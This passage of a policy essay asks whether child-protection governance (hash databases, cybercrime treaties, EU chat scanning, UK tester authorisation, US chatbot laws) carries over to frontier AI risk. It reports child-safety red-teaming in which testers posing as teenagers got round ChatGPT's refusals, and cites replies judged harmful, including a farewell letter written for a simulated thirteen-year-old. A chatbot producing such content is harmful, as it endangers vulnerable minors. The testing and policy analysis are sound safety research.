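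The forum also lacked independent checking. At NCMEC, analysts outside the companies confirm each image before its hash goes on the list, whereas the forum's member companies add hashes themselves. Members can tell one another that they agree or disagree with an entry, but by the end of 2024 they had done so for only about 2% of hashes.

Human Rights Watch (2020) and fifteen other organisations criticised the forum in a letter to its new director. They argued that small companies without enough reviewers would delete every match automatically, and that companies were already removing journalism, satire and records of atrocities, especially from Syria and Yemen. They wanted outsiders to audit the material behind the hashes. They had also refused to sit with government officials on the forum's advisory committee, because they expected their presence to lend approval without giving them influence.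 The legal scholar Bloch-Wehba (2021) objects more broadly that when police and platforms work together, governments build the companies' power into public administration instead of restraining it.

The forum answered that a hash never triggers automatic removal, since each company decides under its own rules. It also paid the consultancy BSR for an independent review, and BSR kept editorial control. The review, *Human Rights Assessment* (Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan, 2021), confirmed much of the criticism. It found a disproportionate focus on Islamist material and noted that only companies had any power to decide. It recommended that the forum define terrorist material by behaviour rather than by group, recruit members outside the United States, and consider sharing decisions with others after two years.

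According to GIFCT's *Updates to Our Human Rights Policy* (2026), the forum adopted a human rights policy in 2022, then expanded it in May 2026 and promised a review of its progress since the assessment. It has let outside researchers study how the database works and has opened its board to more companies, but all the board's members are still companies. A full audit of the database's contents would also be difficult, because the forum stores only numbers, not the original images or videos. This protects users' privacy and makes sharing easier, but an auditor would have no originals to check the numbers against.

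The critics are right about accountability, but this does not show the database does more harm than good. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025) describes a meeting at which one participant thought that the risks to human rights were probably larger if companies did not use such tools at all. Neither side can settle the question without knowing how much legitimate material companies remove by mistake.

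The companies would probably have done something about terrorist videos even without PhotoDNA, since the attacks and the threat of European laws were strong reasons to act. PhotoDNA gave them a design they already trusted and could adopt quickly. The same companies also wanted to cooperate against covert political campaigns, but Douek found in 2020 that they were still exchanging information informally. Such a campaign consists of accounts and behaviour, so there is often no fixed image to put on a list. This contrast supports the weak form of the claim about carry-over, and suggests that an existing tool helps only where it technically suits the new problem.

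Hash matching is poorly suited to most misuse of frontier models, because a person who wants help with a pathogen can word the request in endless ways. Signal sharing, a newer practice, is a better fit. Companies exchange web addresses, usernames and other clues about suspicious accounts, which could help one AI developer warn another about a customer it had banned. The Global Network Initiative's participants considered this a greater danger to privacy than sharing hashes, because a wrong signal casts suspicion on a person.

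### From abuse images to crime treaties

Governments also wrote child protection into treaties on computer crime. The Council of Europe opened the first of these, the Budapest Convention, for signature in November 2001. Members must outlaw nine kinds of offence, including those involving child abuse images (Article 9), hacking, fraud and copyright infringement. They must also let their police search computers, intercept communications when investigating serious offences, and order companies to preserve and hand over data.

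Police can use most of these powers to collect electronic evidence of any crime, and none were ever limited to protecting children. The United States helped write the convention and joined it, as did Japan and most European countries. Russia refused to join and campaigned for a treaty at the United Nations instead.

The UN began work on a cybercrime convention in 2019, at Russia's proposal. Member states approved the text by consensus in December 2024, after five years of negotiation by the count of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The new convention borrows much from the Budapest Convention, including police powers and a network of contacts available around the clock. It goes further on children, with separate articles on abuse material and on grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them. It also covers the sharing of intimate images without consent.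 CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi* lists online exploitation among its main subjects.

The treaty opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. Sixty-five states signed on the first day, according to the United Nations' *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi, Viet Nam* (2025). By the end of the two-day ceremony, 71 states and the European Union had signed, by the UN's later count. Russia, China, Britain and France were among them. The United States had joined the consensus on the text but did not sign in Hanoi. The treaty stays open for signature until 31 December 2026 and takes effect once 40 states have ratified it, according to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime.

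Human rights groups and technology companies opposed the treaty because governments can use it to request electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. In some countries, criticizing the ruler or having a same-sex relationship can carry such a sentence. Supporters point to a clause that forbids using the treaty to suppress human rights, and to a state's right to refuse a request. Iran tried to remove the human rights clause during the final negotiations, but a large majority voted to keep it.

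Child protection probably made the treaty's surveillance powers easier to defend. A government that rejected the treaty would also be rejecting new international rules against grooming, which few ministers would want to explain. But it is hard to show that this decided the outcome. Russia wanted an alternative to the Budapest Convention, many developing countries wanted help collecting evidence from foreign companies, and Western governments feared that a treaty written without them would be worse. Most of the surveillance powers had been in the Budapest Convention for over twenty years, and governments would still have had reasons to include them in a UN treaty that covered only hacking and fraud.

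The Hanoi convention is relevant to severe AI risks mainly because of who signed it. Russia, China and several of their Western rivals accepted the same binding text on a subject close to national security. They could do so partly because the text lets each state decide which acts are serious crimes, so they agreed on a procedure while still disagreeing deeply about how to use it. A treaty on AI incidents could attract the same countries in the same way, but it might then give a government that wants to watch its critics a respectable reason to collect their conversations with AI models.

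### From public platforms to private messages

The European Union tried to extend hash matching within child protection, from platforms that can access their users' pictures to messaging services that cannot. This turned out to be the hardest of the three extensions, although it looks like the easiest because the aim stayed the same.

In end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles a message and only the recipient's phone can restore it. The company carrying the message can't read it, so it can't compare the contents with a list of hashes. WhatsApp and Signal work this way, and Meta began making it the default on Messenger in December 2023. Police and children's charities objected that abuse would continue where nobody could detect it.

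In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation under which a court or independent authority could order a service to look for CSAM. An order could cover known images, new images and attempts at grooming, and encrypted services were not exempt. In practice, most encrypted services would have needed client-side scanning, in which the app checks a picture on the sender's phone before encrypting it and reports a match.

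Supporters argued that a check against known images was narrow because it would reveal nothing about other messages, and that every new copy of a picture harms the child in it again. Opponents replied that a phone that reports on its owner removes the privacy that encryption promises, however short the list of known images is at first. Users could not inspect the list, and a later government could add to it. Scanning for new images and grooming raised a larger problem, because software would have to judge whether a picture showed a child or a conversation was sinister, and it would wrongly flag far more innocent people than matching known images would. Signal said it would rather leave Europe than weaken its encryption.

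The dispute split governments that all wanted to protect children. In November 2023 the European Parliament voted to exempt encrypted messages from detection orders and to limit the orders to suspects. Member states failed to agree for three years. Belgium withdrew a compromise in June 2024 because it lacked the votes. That October the Dutch government withheld its support after its intelligence service warned that scanning software on almost every phone would be a security risk. The debate now involved what Hoffmann called high politics, because officials and soldiers use the same apps as everyone else. Denmark tried again in 2025 and dropped compulsory scanning after Germany opposed it.

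In November 2025 the member states agreed on a position without compulsory scanning. Services would have to assess and reduce the risk to children, and a new EU centre would handle reports and hashes. Companies could continue to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily, as they had since 2021 under a temporary exemption from EU privacy law. Legislators had already extended that exemption once, to 3 April 2026. Governments and Parliament therefore entered negotiations with compulsory scanning of encrypted messages largely ruled out, three and a half years after the Commission had proposed it.

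In Schmitter's terms, the member states' position was closer to encapsulation than to spillover, because it would preserve and improve existing cooperation without much new power over companies. Agreement on the aim was never in doubt, but it was not enough because the remedy burdened everyone who sends private messages. A child-safety rule for AI could meet the same problem if it required developers to read children's conversations with chatbots, since developers often cannot tell which users are children without checking everyone.

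### The price in public trust

A method such as hash matching is easy to copy, but an organisation that outsiders trust takes much longer to build. Companies under pressure after an attack had little reason to wait for one. Danielle Citron, an American legal scholar, calls the spread of a censorship tool from one kind of material to another "censorship creep". Advocates of carry-over would call the same events a success, and both descriptions are accurate.

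Each extension also affects the next debate. Opponents of scanning in Europe already had an example of a list of abuse images leading to lists of other things, because the companies had built a terrorist database in 2016 and had named PhotoDNA as their model. That made a promise to scan only for CSAM harder to believe. It is impossible to say how many votes this changed, and security experts would have fiercely resisted client-side scanning anyway.

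An AI child-safety body would face the same problem from the start. Its founders could write rules that bar it from ever examining anything else. That would reassure companies, privacy groups and suspicious governments, but it would also rule out the carry-over to frontier models that some advocates hope for. Or they could leave its scope open and say so. That would be more honest than extending it later without warning, but they would probably lose some signatures. The Internet Watch Foundation and NCMEC earned much of their authority by keeping to one subject for decades.

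## Child protection and frontier risk in AI policy, 2023 to 2025

Whether a child-safety body should keep its scope open depends partly on how useful its work would be against severe AI risks. Governments have had several chances to find out since both subjects entered AI diplomacy in the same week of 2023, but they have handled the two through separate events, pledges and follow-up bodies.

### Separate events, many of the same companies

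On 30 October 2023 the British government held an event on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Companies including TikTok, Snapchat and Stability AI, which makes image generators, signed a joint statement against such material, with support from the American, German and Australian governments. Two days later Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier models.

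In April 2024 ten AI companies adopted Safety by Design, a set of principles from the American charity Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human. The companies promised to keep child sexual abuse material (CSAM) out of their training data and to check models for risks to children before release. A month later, at the second AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish the level of severe risk they would consider intolerable, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below it. Seven companies made both pledges: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Two of the other three Safety by Design companies, Stability AI and the model-sharing site Civitai, were best known for AI images, which matter much more for CSAM than for biological attacks.

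The third summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced an alliance for children called iRAISE, led by the French non-profit Paris Peace Forum and the organisation everyone.ai. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) listed nine governments as participants: France, Denmark, Norway, Iceland, Bulgaria, Chile, Mexico, Senegal and Togo. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also joined. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit's main declaration and were not on the alliance's list. Far more governments signed the declaration than joined the alliance, but the Forum was still talking to about a dozen other governments and companies, so the difference may be due more to timing than to the subject.

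The follow-up bodies had few members in common. According to the Paris Peace Forum's *iRAISE (International Research-driven Alliance for AI Serving Every child)*, iRAISE's tasks are to write shared guidelines for AI products that children use, encourage long-term studies of how AI affects children, and maintain a network of experts. On frontier risk, governments founded public research bodies called AI safety institutes to test advanced models, and linked them in a network of nine countries and the European Union. France is the only country that belongs to both iRAISE and the institutes' network in its own right, although Denmark and Bulgaria are represented in the network through the EU. An official who made good contacts in iRAISE would rarely meet the same people in the institutes' network.

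### Who knows how to use the tools

Companies and governments use, or could use, several of the same tools for child safety and severe AI risks, but the experts in the two fields are mostly different people.

| Tool | Who has the skills for harms to children | Who has the skills for severe AI risks |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Child psychologists, hotline analysts, developers' safety teams | Biologists, security researchers, AI safety institutes |
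| Outside audit | Online-safety and privacy regulators, consultancies | Security auditors, a few specialist AI evaluators |
| Incident reporting | Hotlines, police, charities such as NCMEC | Cybersecurity agencies, intelligence services, developers |
| Researcher access | Psychologists, public health researchers | Machine-learning researchers, weapons specialists |
| Age checks | Identity-checking companies, privacy engineers | Staff who screen customers at banks and laboratory suppliers |

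Some people could work on either child safety or severe AI risks. An engineer who can run ten thousand automated conversations with a chatbot can run them on any subject, and a lawyer who has negotiated access to one unreleased model will find the next contract easier. But they would need a specialist in each field to judge whether the chatbot's answers are dangerous.

### Testing a chatbot with a simulated teenager

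To find out whether a chatbot encourages self-harm in vulnerable teenagers, testers can pose as children in crisis, since experimenting on real ones would be unethical. They open accounts with a child's age, send messages that a distressed child might write, and grade the replies against criteria that clinicians have agreed on. For example, a reply fails if it gives dangerous information or discourages the child from telling an adult. The testers then try simple ways of getting round a refusal, because teenagers will do the same.

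The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, published a child safety test of ChatGPT in November 2026. It judged 41% of the replies harmful, and 82% once testers used simple tricks, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). In one case the chatbot wrote a farewell letter for a simulated thirteen-year-old.

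*Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what appears to be the same test in more detail. The researchers set up four accounts for thirteen-year-olds, one each in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Canada. They linked each to a parent's account and waited at least a day before starting. They judged 49 of the first 120 answers harmful. The British and Irish parent accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, but the American and Canadian ones had received nothing at least five days after testing ended.

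If the 120 answers were independent, the true rate for questions like these would probably lie between 32% and 50%. The uncertainty is larger than that because all the answers came from only four accounts. The testers chose the questions, so the 41% rate does not measure how often ordinary teenagers receive harmful replies. None of the accounts was registered with a false age, so the test could not show what happens when a child claims to be an adult. These limits do not excuse the farewell letter, because even one reply that could cause this kind of harm is a failure.

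Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for families, had run its own test a month earlier. Fried reports in *Not safe for kids* (2026) that the group called ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" to teenagers. Its testers sent 450 prompts and triggered only two alerts to parents. OpenAI disputed the findings and defended the way it links accounts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The number of alerts is hard to interpret because many of the prompts may not have called for one. It would be more useful to know how many crises the testers simulated and how many of those the parents heard about.

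Both groups tested a product that anyone could use. Testing it before release would have required OpenAI's permission, and probably a contract.

### Testing for help with a biological weapon

Testers who study biological weapons ask whether a model gives someone more help than they could get elsewhere, which specialists call *uplift*. They need to compare people who have the model with people who do not, because an alarming answer alone does not prove uplift. The answer may be wrong, or a library may have the same information.

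Evaluators usually start with automated exams of biological knowledge, which are cheap and show whether a model needs closer testing. Specialists then question the model at length, often with its usual safeguards removed, to find out what an attacker who defeated those safeguards could learn. The most convincing and expensive step is a controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model on harmless tasks that require similar skills, and experts mark the results without knowing who had help.

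In January 2024, OpenAI published an early trial of this kind, which used written questions. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with student-level knowledge. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group could also use GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Models have since improved so much that the result is no guide to current ones, but the method is still sound.

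Trials of whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work need many people. Suppose 4 of 40 beginners (10%) complete a harmless laboratory task using only the internet, and 10 of another 40 (25%) complete it with a model's help. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 1 percentage point to a gain of 31. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would narrow to a gain of between 8 and 22 points. A laboratory trial with 400 people needs a large budget and months of work, far more than a charity needs to test a chatbot with four accounts.

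A team that had tested chatbots for self-harm risks could reuse its access contract in a test for biological risks, along with its software for sending prompts and storing the replies securely. It could also reuse its method of giving the same reply to two graders and measuring how often they disagree. Its habit of testing with both ordinary and determined users in mind would help too. But it would need new questions, new graders and probably security clearances.

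The team would also have to publish less. A charity can release most of its prompts and replies so that others can repeat the test, but detailed results from a biological test could help an attacker choose which model to use and what to ask. Outsiders would therefore have to take more on trust. Experience in child safety may help most here, because a laboratory that has kept developers' secrets for years and still published findings they disliked would be easier to believe about pathogens than a new one.

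### The legal bar on testing for CSAM

In Britain it is a crime to make an indecent image of a child, including with AI. A developer that tests whether its own model can produce CSAM may therefore commit a crime if the model produces such an image. The Home Office wrote in the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk". They have had to rely on indirect evidence, such as the contents of the training data, and cannot properly check whether a safeguard works.

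The government proposed a solution in November 2025. An earlier draft of its bill already allowed ministers to authorise tests of software that makes abuse images. David Hanson, the Home Office minister responsible, explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that new clauses extended this to models that give advice on grooming, and to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The news site DIGIT reported that the government had approved charities and technology companies as "authorised testers" to examine AI tools before release.

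That was premature, because the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* only gives a minister the power to create such a scheme. The minister must first consult the Scottish and Northern Irish governments where the rules affect their powers, then write regulations and get Parliament's approval. After that, the minister can authorise testers, set conditions, charge fees and withdraw permission. Testers who break the conditions could face a fine. Parliament would not vote on each tester, because the Home Office wants to approve new ones quickly. In a House of Lords debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the government promised that the conditions would be "rigorous".

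The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the government's page on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and the power to make regulations took effect on 29 June. No regulations appear to have followed by early December, so companies and charities still have no new defence. The Act also creates an offence of making or possessing a tool adapted to produce abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years, but the offence is not yet in force. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, the testing scheme could let approved organisations possess these tools to study them.

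The Act lists the offences for which a minister can provide a defence, and lets the minister change the list with Parliament's approval. Advocates of carry-over might want a later government to use this power to add weapons offences. A court might well reject that use, because everything on the list concerns obscene or abusive material and the Home Office justified the power as a way to keep up with changes in the law on prohibited images. The change would also do little for biologists, who can generally question a model about pathogens without breaking the law but often lack access to the model. Advocates could borrow more from the scheme's design, in which the state vets testers, lets them handle dangerous material under conditions and punishes them if they are careless.

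The Act permits tests but does not require them. In December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of frontier models. He pointed out that the United States and China dominate frontier development and warned that Britain could lose access to foreign technology if it acted alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). Seven months after Parliament had accepted the case for testing models to protect children, the government was still unwilling to require tests for severe risks. The CSAM testing scheme may be too new to have had much influence, but even a well-run scheme would not answer Reynolds's objection about losing access to powerful technology.

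### Audits, incident reports and research

An outside auditor checks whether a company does what it promises, rather than testing a model's answers. For child safety, the auditor might examine how a developer screened its training data and whether it switches on protective settings for minors. For severe risks, the auditor might check how well the company guards its model's parameters against theft, and whether staff completed the promised tests before using a model internally. The British government expects a new field called AI verification to help check such claims. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), it promised details of its support for the field within months.

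A US federal agency crash-tests cars and gives them up to five stars for safety. Most manufacturers take part willingly because safety sells cars. In *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, written in late 2024, the Washington think tank CSIS hoped that AI safety institutes could play a similar role. The idea seems better suited to child safety than to severe risks, since parents might well choose a chatbot with five stars. Few customers will pay more for a model because it is less able to help strangers make weapons, although businesses may pay for one that is hard to hijack. Audits for severe risks would therefore depend more on legal duties or government pressure.

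Auditors in child safety and severe AI risk could use the same rules on who pays them, which records they may see and whether the company can edit their report. Audits in both fields would also be weaker if the auditors could not see the original evidence, as with the terrorist-content database.

Incident reporting is hard to share between child protection and work on severe AI risks. Child protection already has the CyberTipline, while the British government is still considering how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses, possibly under its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government is also deciding how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which can carry out complex tasks with little supervision and could cause damage faster than existing emergency plans assume.

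A CSAM report should lead police to an offender or a victim, while a near-miss report should help other developers avoid the same mistake. A company is more likely to report a near miss if it does not expect punishment. Airlines learn a lot from near misses partly because many countries protect staff who report honest errors. An office that received both kinds of report would have to keep them separate, or developers might see any report as an admission of guilt. It could still use the same secure systems for both, the same staff to sort urgent reports from routine ones, and the same up-to-date list of contacts in each country.

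Amazon submitted many child protection reports that police could not use. Reporting of severe AI incidents could avoid this problem with a form that covers which version of the model was involved, which safeguard failed and whether the danger continues.

Researchers who study children mostly need data about people, such as how long children talk to chatbots, what they talk about, and how they are doing a year later. The long-term studies that iRAISE calls for depend on access to this data, which puts children's privacy at risk. Researchers who study severe risks need access to the model itself, sometimes without its safeguards, and that access could expose trade secrets or dangerous abilities.

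Even so, a developer could protect both groups of researchers with much the same arrangements. It could vet them, let them work on its secure computers, and check their results for private or hazardous details, without having the right to block criticism. Both groups also need a promise that the company will not close their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use. A researcher who poses as a thirteen-year-old, for example, may well break those terms.

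### Age checks and identity checks

Age checks have no direct use against severe risks, since people who plan a biological attack are likely to be adults. But a service that can check a user's age can often check other facts about them. A developer might offer its model's most advanced biological functions only to people who can prove that they work at a recognised laboratory. Companies could use the same suppliers for both checks, and the same privacy techniques, which let someone prove one fact, such as being over 18, without giving a name.

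Identity checks can tolerate more error when they are used to protect children than when they are used to stop attackers. Suppose a check works 95% of the time. If 1,000 thirteen-year-olds try to pass as adults, it stops about 950 of them, which is a large benefit despite the 50 who get through. If 20 would-be attackers try to pass as biologists, the chance of stopping all of them is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so at least one will probably get through, and one may be enough to cause severe harm. Attackers can also try repeatedly, buy a real scientist's account or download an open-weight model, which requires no account. An identity check can still slow them down and leave a record for investigators, but a developer could not safely rely on it as the main defence.

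### The safety institutes and their network

The AI safety institutes are where specialists in child protection and frontier risk are most likely to work together. Britain and the United States announced the first two at the Bletchley summit, and Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024. At the Seoul summit that May, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network to connect the institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November. CSIS listed the institutes' main functions as research, guidance and pre-release testing of models with developers. The institutes concentrated on the most advanced models, but CSIS described the risks as ranging from deepfakes to bioterrorism, so their scope included some harms to children from the start.

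The network has since dropped the word "safety" from its name. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator, according to the British government's press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It now concentrates on the science behind evaluations, as described in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The United States is still a member, and NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the American institute, wrote that the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

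The AI Security Institute (2026), Britain's member of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, listed the same ten members that had founded the network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not among them. In July 2026 the network published *Best Practice* (2026), which gives advice on automated tests of language models. Its early sections cover how to decide what a test is for and how to choose one. Someone testing a homework tutor has to make the same decisions, so child-safety researchers could borrow from the network as easily as the network could borrow from them.

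A less political agenda probably helped keep the network together after the American government turned against the language of AI safety. The approach resembles Mitrany's, since experts can agree on how to measure something even when their governments disagree about what to do with the result. But the network's members have promised one another only methods and advice, and none has agreed to delay a model because it did badly in another member's tests.

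At least one AI safety institute has taken on child protection. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse of AI, including AI-generated child abuse images. This work has a lower profile than the rest of the institute's research. In October 2026 the institute featured its studies of hacking and persuasion more prominently on its website.

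Britain built an institute for frontier risks, with engineers, secure computers and agreements with developers, and then used it to help protect children, which is the reverse of the carry-over that advocates expect. The government did not need an agreement on child safety to found the institute or to persuade companies to open their models to it. Once the Home Office has its regulations in place, the institute would be an obvious candidate to become an authorised tester.

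## Child-safety laws for AI in the United States and Europe, 2025 to 2026

Britain founded an institute for frontier risks and later gave it work on child abuse images. The United States is a better place to study whether action on child safety leads to action on frontier risks, because parents' lawsuits made chatbots a national issue there while legislators were still deciding whether to regulate frontier models.

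### Lawsuits and a Senate hearing

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had deepened his suicidal thinking instead of steering him towards help. Juliana, the daughter of Cynthia Montoya from Colorado, died within a year of starting to use chatbots at 13, according to *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026). The chatbots' role in these deaths is alleged, and suicide rarely has a single cause, but legislators could point to identifiable victims in these cases, which they could not do for frontier AI risks.

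Within weeks of the Raine lawsuit, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, opened inquiries into seven technology companies, and bereaved parents testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 September. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media also testified. In written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record*, Torney (2025) called independent testing essential and warned that companies' terms of service put outside testers at legal risk.

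### Four predictions about the effect on frontier rules

In November 2025, Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* collected views from several specialists who disagreed about how attention to child safety would affect wider AI safety. It cited polls in which 90% of Americans wanted Congress to prioritize protecting children from AI over growth in the technology sector, and 78% of Britons wanted safety checks on AI products before children could use them.

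Danny Weiss, Common Sense Media's chief advocacy officer, was the most hopeful. He thought concern for children had made safety a subject of debate in its own right, whereas politicians had previously talked mainly about beating China. He also wanted companies to test AI products before children used them, as manufacturers test car seats. Testers who asked what harm a product could do and how to prevent it might also find dangers to other people.

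Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, argued that flattery and manipulation work on adults too, so a company that designs them out of a chatbot protects everyone who uses it. She favoured regulating how companies design products over listing harms one by one, because a list leaves out harms nobody has thought of yet. This is a good argument for safer chatbots, but a weaker one that work on child safety will carry over to severe AI risks, since a chatbot that never flatters anyone might still help a competent biologist make a weapon.

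Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, was glad that policymakers cared about children but feared a patchwork of laws, each aimed at a different risk. He would have preferred federal transparency and auditing rules for frontier companies that covered harm to children among other risks. Child safety would then benefit from a general framework, which reverses the usual idea that agreement on child safety comes first and leads to broader cooperation.

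In *AI & Child Safety*, written soon after the Raine lawsuit, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argued that age checks and special modes for children would fail because teenagers lie about their age or move to less careful services. He warned that companies could still use these measures to shift the blame. After the next death, a developer could say that it had followed the rules and that the child or the parents had got round them. Meanwhile, the public would think that politicians had dealt with the problem. Leicht wanted legislators to use the moment, before party positions hardened, to address the larger question of how to govern persuasive AI systems and the people who come to depend on them.

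Leicht and Weiss agree that child safety creates political will, but disagree about whether passing a narrow law preserves it or uses it up. If Leicht is right, bills on frontier AI should do worse where legislators have already passed rules on chatbots and children. If Weiss is right, those bills should do better there, and some of the same people or provisions should appear in both the child-safety rules and the frontier bills.

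### The Senate vote on state AI laws

The first large test came in May 2025, before most of the lawsuits, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. This moratorium was an extreme form of pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject, because Congress was offering almost no national rules to replace them.

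Ted Cruz, the Republican senator leading the effort, negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had campaigned for years for children's online safety. The deal would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on child safety and on performers' voices and likenesses. But an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and child-safety groups feared that companies would use this phrase to challenge almost any worthwhile law. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day, saying that it could let large technology companies keep exploiting children. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, a margin also reported in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

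The senator whose support Cruz had sought withdrew it largely over child safety, and her withdrawal left states free to pass frontier laws later that year. The moratorium might have failed anyway. Republican governors disliked losing power to Washington, state attorneys general of both parties had objected, and musicians objected for their own reasons. The 99 votes against the moratorium are a poor measure of opposition, because senators who had been willing to accept it had no reason to defend it once the deal collapsed.

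This is the best American evidence for Weiss's view, but it concerns a particular kind of cooperation, defending the states' power to regulate AI. People who wanted to protect children and people who feared severe AI risks both needed Congress to leave that power in place. They could defend it together without agreeing on what the states should do next.

### Three bills in California

California came closest to deciding on child safety and frontier risk at the same time. Governor Gavin Newsom acted on three relevant bills within two weeks. The table includes two versions of AB 1064 because legislators changed it so much.

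| Bill | Main requirement | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report critical incidents and do not punish whistleblowers | Newsom signed it on 29 September |
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots follow a protocol when users mention suicide; known minors get reminders every three hours that they are talking to AI | Newsom signed it on 13 October |
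| AB 1064, early version | AI products for children go through a safety audit | Legislators dropped the audit |
| AB 1064, final version | Companies keep companion chatbots from minors if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other harms | Newsom vetoed it on 13 October |

The text of SB 53 came from an existing debate over frontier AI, not from the campaign to protect children. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, had introduced a tougher frontier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, eight months before Garcia sued Character.AI. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, asked a group of experts for advice, and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. Concern about chatbots may have made him more willing to sign it.

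The two campaigns shared at least one ally. In its *Statement On CA Governor Newsom's AI Task Force Findings*, Common Sense Media supported SB 53 and named AB 1064 as a bill it was sponsoring. It described SB 53 mainly as protection for whistleblowers, which is useful to a children's group because the next damaging disclosure from an AI company may be about teenagers. This is a small example of a child-safety organisation lending its reputation to a frontier AI law.

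California's experience gives little support to Leicht's fear that a narrow law would take the place of a broad one. Newsom signed the frontier law first, so the chatbot law could not have used up support that the frontier law needed. New York's legislators acted in the opposite order, putting safeguards for companion chatbots into the state budget in May 2025 and passing the RAISE Act, a frontier law, a month later. In 2026, Illinois followed with a frontier law that requires outside audits. At least in these states, legislators had time for both subjects.

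The history of AB 1064 gives less reason for optimism. The audit in the early version was the provision most likely to carry over to other products, but legislators removed it before the bill reached the governor. Newsom then vetoed the rest because he thought it so broad that it might lead to "a total ban" on minors using these products. The disclosure and reminder requirements of SB 243 became law, but they have less potential to be extended.

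In 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a narrower audit requirement, in a California measure under which independent auditors would look for risks to children and report them to the state's attorney general. Companies would also have to assess child-safety risks every year, including the likelihood of severe harm. Other online safety groups thought the protections too weak, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. Auditors under such a law would gain useful experience of inspecting AI companies, but would have no reason to examine risks from pathogens.

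Livingstone's prediction was more accurate. SB 243 requires a suicide protocol for users of any age, so adults in crisis also benefit from a law that legislators passed largely because of teenagers. The law extends protection to more people but still addresses the same kind of harm, much as the ozone treaty expanded to cover a new gas.

The patchwork of state laws that Brundage described also appeared. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose 2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills introduced by state legislators by August 2026. Ambrose, who works for a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, objects that many of these bills copy failed social media rules. McQue found that Google and other companies were helping to write state chatbot laws while trying to exempt some of their main products. This fits Leicht's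 suspicion that companies would rather shape a narrow law than face a broad one, although any industry would try to do the same with a law on frontier AI.

### Children's bills in Congress

In October 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act. It would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbot companies to check users' ages, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots draw minors into sexual conversations or encourage suicide. It does not address biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

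A month earlier, Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers of the most advanced models take part in a federal testing programme before release. The two senators had proposed licences for powerful general-purpose models in 2023, before the first of the lawsuits. They were already worried about AI in general and took up each danger as the chance arose, so their support for both causes doesn't show that concern for children leads politicians to take up frontier risk. Politicians like them can still be excellent allies for both causes.

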